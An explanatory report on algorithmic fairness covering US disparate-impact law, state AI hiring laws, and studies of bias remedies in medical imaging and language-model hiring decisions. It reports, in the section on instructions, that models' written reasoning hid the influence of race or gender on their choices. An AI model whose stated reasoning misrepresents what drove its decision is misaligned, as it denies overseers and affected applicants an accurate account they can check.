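Supporters of disparate-impact liability cite cases such as *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and it had not shown that either predicted job performance. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal even without a discriminatory purpose. This reasoning suits machine learning because a model can learn a harmful proxy without anyone intending it. Liability also gives companies a reason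 to look for alternative models, and several models can often predict equally well but differ in how unequal their results are across groups.

Opponents argue that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their results by race, which is itself disparate treatment. In a June 2026 opinion quoted by FindLaw, the Justice Department asserted that the longstanding guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII." Opponents also argue that groups may differ in qualifications for reasons employers don't control, and that some gaps are due to chance.

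In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The city needed strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case if it used the results, and it did not have that evidence.

These objections are strongest against treating the four-fifths rule as a quota. They are weaker against the statute, which treats a gap only as the start of an inquiry and lets an employer keep a practice it shows to be necessary. A company that drops an irrelevant requirement for everyone has not treated anyone differently by race, even if a racial gap led it to check the requirement. Adjusting each group's threshold until selection rates match is much harder to defend, because it applies different standards to people by race.

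### State laws

US states have adopted different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The state also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Bias testing is optional under these regulations, but a court can consider whether an employer did any and how good it was. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that also cover automated tools.

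Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, instead prohibits developing or using systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but postponed it in 2025.

An employer that uses one hiring tool nationwide may therefore be liable in Illinois, but not under the Texas AI law, for a gap it did not intend. DLA Piper advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact even though the federal government has pulled back.

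## Experiments on remedies, and the case for not building some systems

An organisation whose audit finds a gap between groups can change the data, the training, the model's internal representation, the decision threshold or the prompt. The choice depends partly on what the organisation controls. A hospital that bought a finished model usually can't retrain it, and a lender with no data on race can't set thresholds by race.

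| Where the remedy acts | Example | Needs group labels? | Needs retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Distorting or cropping images | No | Usually |
| Training | Rewarding embeddings that ignore the group | For the training data | Yes |
| Internal representation | Removing a direction from the embeddings | To fit the edit | Not of the main model |
| Threshold | A different cut-off for each group | For everyone scored | No |
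| Prompt | An instruction not to discriminate | No | No |

### Changing the images

Augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its data. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested it on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them and bent them as a fisheye lens would. They hoped the distortions would break up the patterns that reveal race, age and sex but leave the signs of disease visible.

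| | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for recognising Black patients | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| AUROC for recognising sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Racial gap in diagnostic error rate | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Age gap | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| Sex gap | 2.7 | 2.1 |

These results fit the theory poorly. The racial gap barely changed although race became much harder to recognise, while the sex gap shrank by the largest proportion even though sex stayed almost as easy to recognise. All three changes are small compared with their margins of error. The gaps in AUROC between age groups and between the sexes grew slightly, and average AUROC for the diagnoses fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

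Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried gentler changes. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the picture down to a box that contains the lungs. A third method, CLAHE, evens out contrast in small tiles. They trained models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Stanford, with these results:

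| | AUROC of race probe | Diagnostic AUROC | Racial gap in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping looks best, since it weakened the encoding of race and narrowed the gap with almost no downside. Masking hid race most effectively but did not narrow the gap, and CLAHE narrowed it without hiding race. Sutariya and Petersen give no margins of error for the gaps, and on the Boston images cropping widened the gap slightly. Both studies suggest that developers who want smaller gaps should measure them directly, because making race harder for a probe to detect does not reliably narrow them.

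### Training a model to ignore the group

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which don't normally show them a patient's race. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, by Caruso, describes a December 2025 study, led from Harvard Medical School, which found that AI models can infer such information from the slides. The team tested four models on 20 types of cancer. Performance differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models struggled to tell one type of lung cancer from another when the patient was male or African American, and one type of breast cancer from another when the patient was younger.

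The team proposed three causes. Some groups supplied fewer slides, although gaps also appeared where the numbers were similar. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so a model trains on more examples of those cancers from those groups. And a model may use the visible effects of a genetic mutation to identify a particular cancer, then do worse in groups where that mutation is rarer. Collecting more slides would directly address only the first cause.

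The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which *Fairness-aware supervised hierarchical contrastive semantic learning for sexual dimorphism analysis* describes as pulling similar samples together and pushing dissimilar ones apart. Training adjusts the network to change the distances between the embeddings of different slides. FAIR-Path emphasises differences between cancer types and plays down differences between demographic groups, so a slide from a Black woman should end up close to one from a white man with the same cancer and far from one that shows a different cancer.

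FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by about 88%, the largest improvement among the image studies here. That improvement may not carry over fully to new hospitals, where corrected X-ray models have often lost their fairness. Tsai (2026), who also worked on FAIR-Path, tested a later contrastive method for pathology slides in *A Framework for Trustworthy Multi-Task Prediction and Fairness Inference*. Tsai reports that this method mitigated about 74% of the statistically significant gaps in the training datasets but only 44% in outside datasets.

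Better general-purpose models may also reduce bias without fairness training. In another pathology study, larger foundation models partly reduced the gaps, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*.

### Erasing a direction

Erasure edits the embeddings of a finished model. The simplest version finds the direction from one group's average embedding to the other's and scales it to length 1. Calling this direction u, it changes each embedding v to

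v′ = v − (v · u) u

Here v · u means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives the embedding's position along u. In this example, each embedding has two numbers and u is (0.6, 0.8):

| Person | Embedding | v · u | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| Woman 2 | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−4, 3) |
| Man 1 | (−3, −4) | −5 | (0, 0) |
| Man 2 | (−6, −8) | −10 | (0, 0) |

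Both groups now average (0, 0). The men lie midway between the two women, so no straight line can separate the groups and a linear classifier can't tell them apart. But a neural network can easily learn that anyone whose numbers are not both zero is a woman.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much information survives erasure in practice, using short biographies labelled by gender and tweets labelled by race. After the best earlier method was applied, nonlinear classifiers still recovered the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing. Their own method repeatedly trains small networks to weaken linear and nonlinear links with the attribute while preserving information useful for the task. It brought accuracy close to guessing, but failing to recover an attribute does not prove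 that the attribute is gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees, and proposes one with guarantees under stated conditions.

Successful erasure can also create a new gap. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, and a model scores ill patients 10 points higher than healthy ones in both groups. Group A's average score is then 3 points higher than group B's, because 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3. Erasure makes the two averages equal. If illness still adds 10 points in each group, patients in group A now score 3 points lower than equally ill patients in group B. With one threshold for everyone, the model will miss a larger share of ill people in group A than in group B.

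*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a diagnosis and an attribute are associated, linear erasure of the attribute cannot leave a score that both predicts the diagnosis and has the same average in both groups among people with the same diagnosis. This is another form of the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds.

Their alternative equalises the groups' averages separately among ill and healthy people, which keeps the 3-point difference that illness explains. They tested it on X-rays of collapsed lungs, with the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under ordinary erasure. To fit it, developers need labels for both the diagnosis and the attribute, and nonlinear information about the attribute can still survive.

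Erasing information achieves little if the model was not using it. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, researchers removed the features that a cancer model shared with a race predictor. Performance for the three largest racial groups changed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A group-specific threshold changes the score that members of a group need to pass, without changing the model. Suppose a company scores recorded interviews, and its speech recognition mistranscribes the answers of group B, so everyone in that group scores 10 points lower than an equally good applicant in group A. Each group has 40 suitable and 60 unsuitable applicants.

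| Group and threshold | Suitable people advanced | Unsuitable people advanced |
|---|---|---|
| A, 60 | 32 (80%) | 12 (20%) |
| B, 60 | 20 (50%) | 3 (5%) |
| B, 50 | 32 (80%) | 12 (20%) |
| A, 50 | 38 (95%) | 30 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold to 50 for group B alone makes both error rates equal. Lowering it for everyone would help group B just as much, but the company would also advance half of group A's unsuitable applicants.

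Supporters of separate thresholds argue that they correct for a faulty measurement. A score of 55 in group B means the same as 65 in group A, so a single threshold treats equally good applicants differently. Opponents reply that with separate thresholds, two people with a score of 55 get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban does not list disability, and a disabled applicant may be entitled to an accommodation, such as captions or a different test.

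The case for repair depends on the scores being wrong for one group. If a score of 55 means the same chance of success in both groups, and only their base rates differ, separate thresholds give different decisions to people with the same prospects. The company may also misjudge the size of the correction. The race multiplier in the old American formula for kidney function was also meant to correct a measurement, and it made Black patients lose waiting-time credit toward transplants.

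Fixing the speech recognition would be better than either threshold, because it would help group B without requiring the company to record who is in the group or to hold anyone to a different standard.

### Instructions and internal edits

Telling a language model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy, and it works in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. The gaps between groups were close to zero when the prompt included any of four anti-bias instructions.

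They then kept the instructions and added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

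The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence of race or gender. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, its reasoning never mentioned either. These models are now old, so the size of the gaps may be out of date, but an employer that tests its instruction only on a bare résumé could still miss a similar problem.

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy edits the model's internal state:

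1. Use invented examples to find the direction between two groups' average internal states, as for a steering vector.
2. Adjust it for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to a direction u of length 1.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. At every layer and every piece of text, replace the internal state v with v − (v · u − b) u.

If one group averages 6 along the direction and the other 2, the edit moves every state to 4. Simple erasure would move them all to 0, which might be an unusual value for the model. In early trials, simple erasure damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

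The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, which matters because anonymised résumés still reveal a lot about applicants. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer using a closed commercial model can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and did not test disability.

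Instructions can also change decisions in ways that a group average hides. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), two models made yes-or-no decisions about people in 65 scenarios, with and without being told their race and gender. The table shows how far each model's answers moved, on average, from those it gave without this information, measured in log odds of "yes". A shift of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

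| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the average gaps between groups, but they made individual answers less like those the model gave without seeing race and gender. It worked better to send a fresh copy of the model the text with race and gender removed. Models that could do this themselves often did not, and Qwen usually left gendered pronouns in the text. An employer would do better to have ordinary software remove these details first, although it cannot remove every clue.

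Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four techniques to ten models, each aimed at bias by race, gender, religion or profession. Reducing one kind of bias often increased another or made the models less coherent. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training helped women and Black candidates overall, but introduced an extra penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when they had no work experience.

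The best remedy also depends on the bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that prompts made models 2 to 10 points more likely to continue an African American English text in the same dialect, while steering made them 18 to 24 points more likely to do so. In hiring, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in a job advert could lead models to favour non-white candidates, while wording about cultural fit could lead them to penalise those candidates. A single standard correction could therefore increase the bias in some models.

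### When fairness costs accuracy

Making a model fairer sometimes makes it less accurate, but the effect varies. In *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, a correction to a COVID-19 detector narrowed gaps by age and sex at a similar AUROC, but AUROC fell when it narrowed the gap by race. *Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning* describes eye-disease models that became both fairer and more accurate when they also learned to use visible, disease-related features of the retina.

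A remedy is likely to reduce accuracy if it removes information that helps predict the recorded outcome, so erasing an attribute does more damage when the attribute and the task are strongly associated. A remedy can leave accuracy unchanged, or even improve it, if it removes irrelevant information or adds useful information about people the model served badly. The loss also depends on the quality of the model. When Akbari and colleagues erased gender from biographies, they lost much less information about people's occupations with embeddings from DeepSeek than with those from BERT, an older and smaller model.

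Accuracy scores can also make a good remedy look bad. If managers wrongly labelled suitable women as unsuitable, the predictions of a model that corrects their mistake will differ from those labels, so the model will appear less accurate. A remedy can also narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for both. For example, a model that detects 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another could close the gap by detecting 78% in each. Evaluations therefore need to report each group's results alongside the gap.

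### Refuse or repair?

Repairing a biased system makes sense only if a fairer version would be worth having. Critics of face analysis argue that this isn't true of software that infers gender, sexuality or character from a face. No training data can make a gender classifier reliable for people whose faces don't reveal their gender. A criminality classifier has an even weaker basis, and equalising its error rates across groups wouldn't strengthen it.

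When such an inference does work, its accuracy can make it dangerous. A tool that reliably identified gay men would do the most harm in a country that prosecutes them, and passing a fairness audit could even help the vendor sell it.

Organizations often lose little by not building a system, because they can do the job another way. A form can ask people their gender, and an airport scanner can search for objects without sorting bodies by sex. Microsoft and the European Union have rejected some of these uses.

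But refusing whole technologies would hurt people whom current systems exclude. People who stammer benefit when speech recognition stops cutting them off. Skin cancer datasets mostly show lighter skin, and *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* warns that this raises the risk of wrong or delayed diagnoses for people with darker skin. Those patients would gain nothing if developers abandoned the diagnostic tools, while other patients would still have their dermatologists. A blind person may want to know what the people in a photograph look like, as a sighted person would.

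These examples are much easier to defend than a criminality classifier, because there is a fact for the system to get right and the person affected usually wants the answer. Developers can still limit what the system infers. A picture description can mention a beard or a long dress without stating anyone's gender.

It is harder to decide whether police face recognition should be fixed or not built at all. The task has a correct answer, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and fewer false matches for Black women would reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. But the people in the database did not ask for the searches, and better accuracy gives police a reason to run more of them. If a fix halves the rate of false matches and police then search three times as often, the number of false matches rises by half.
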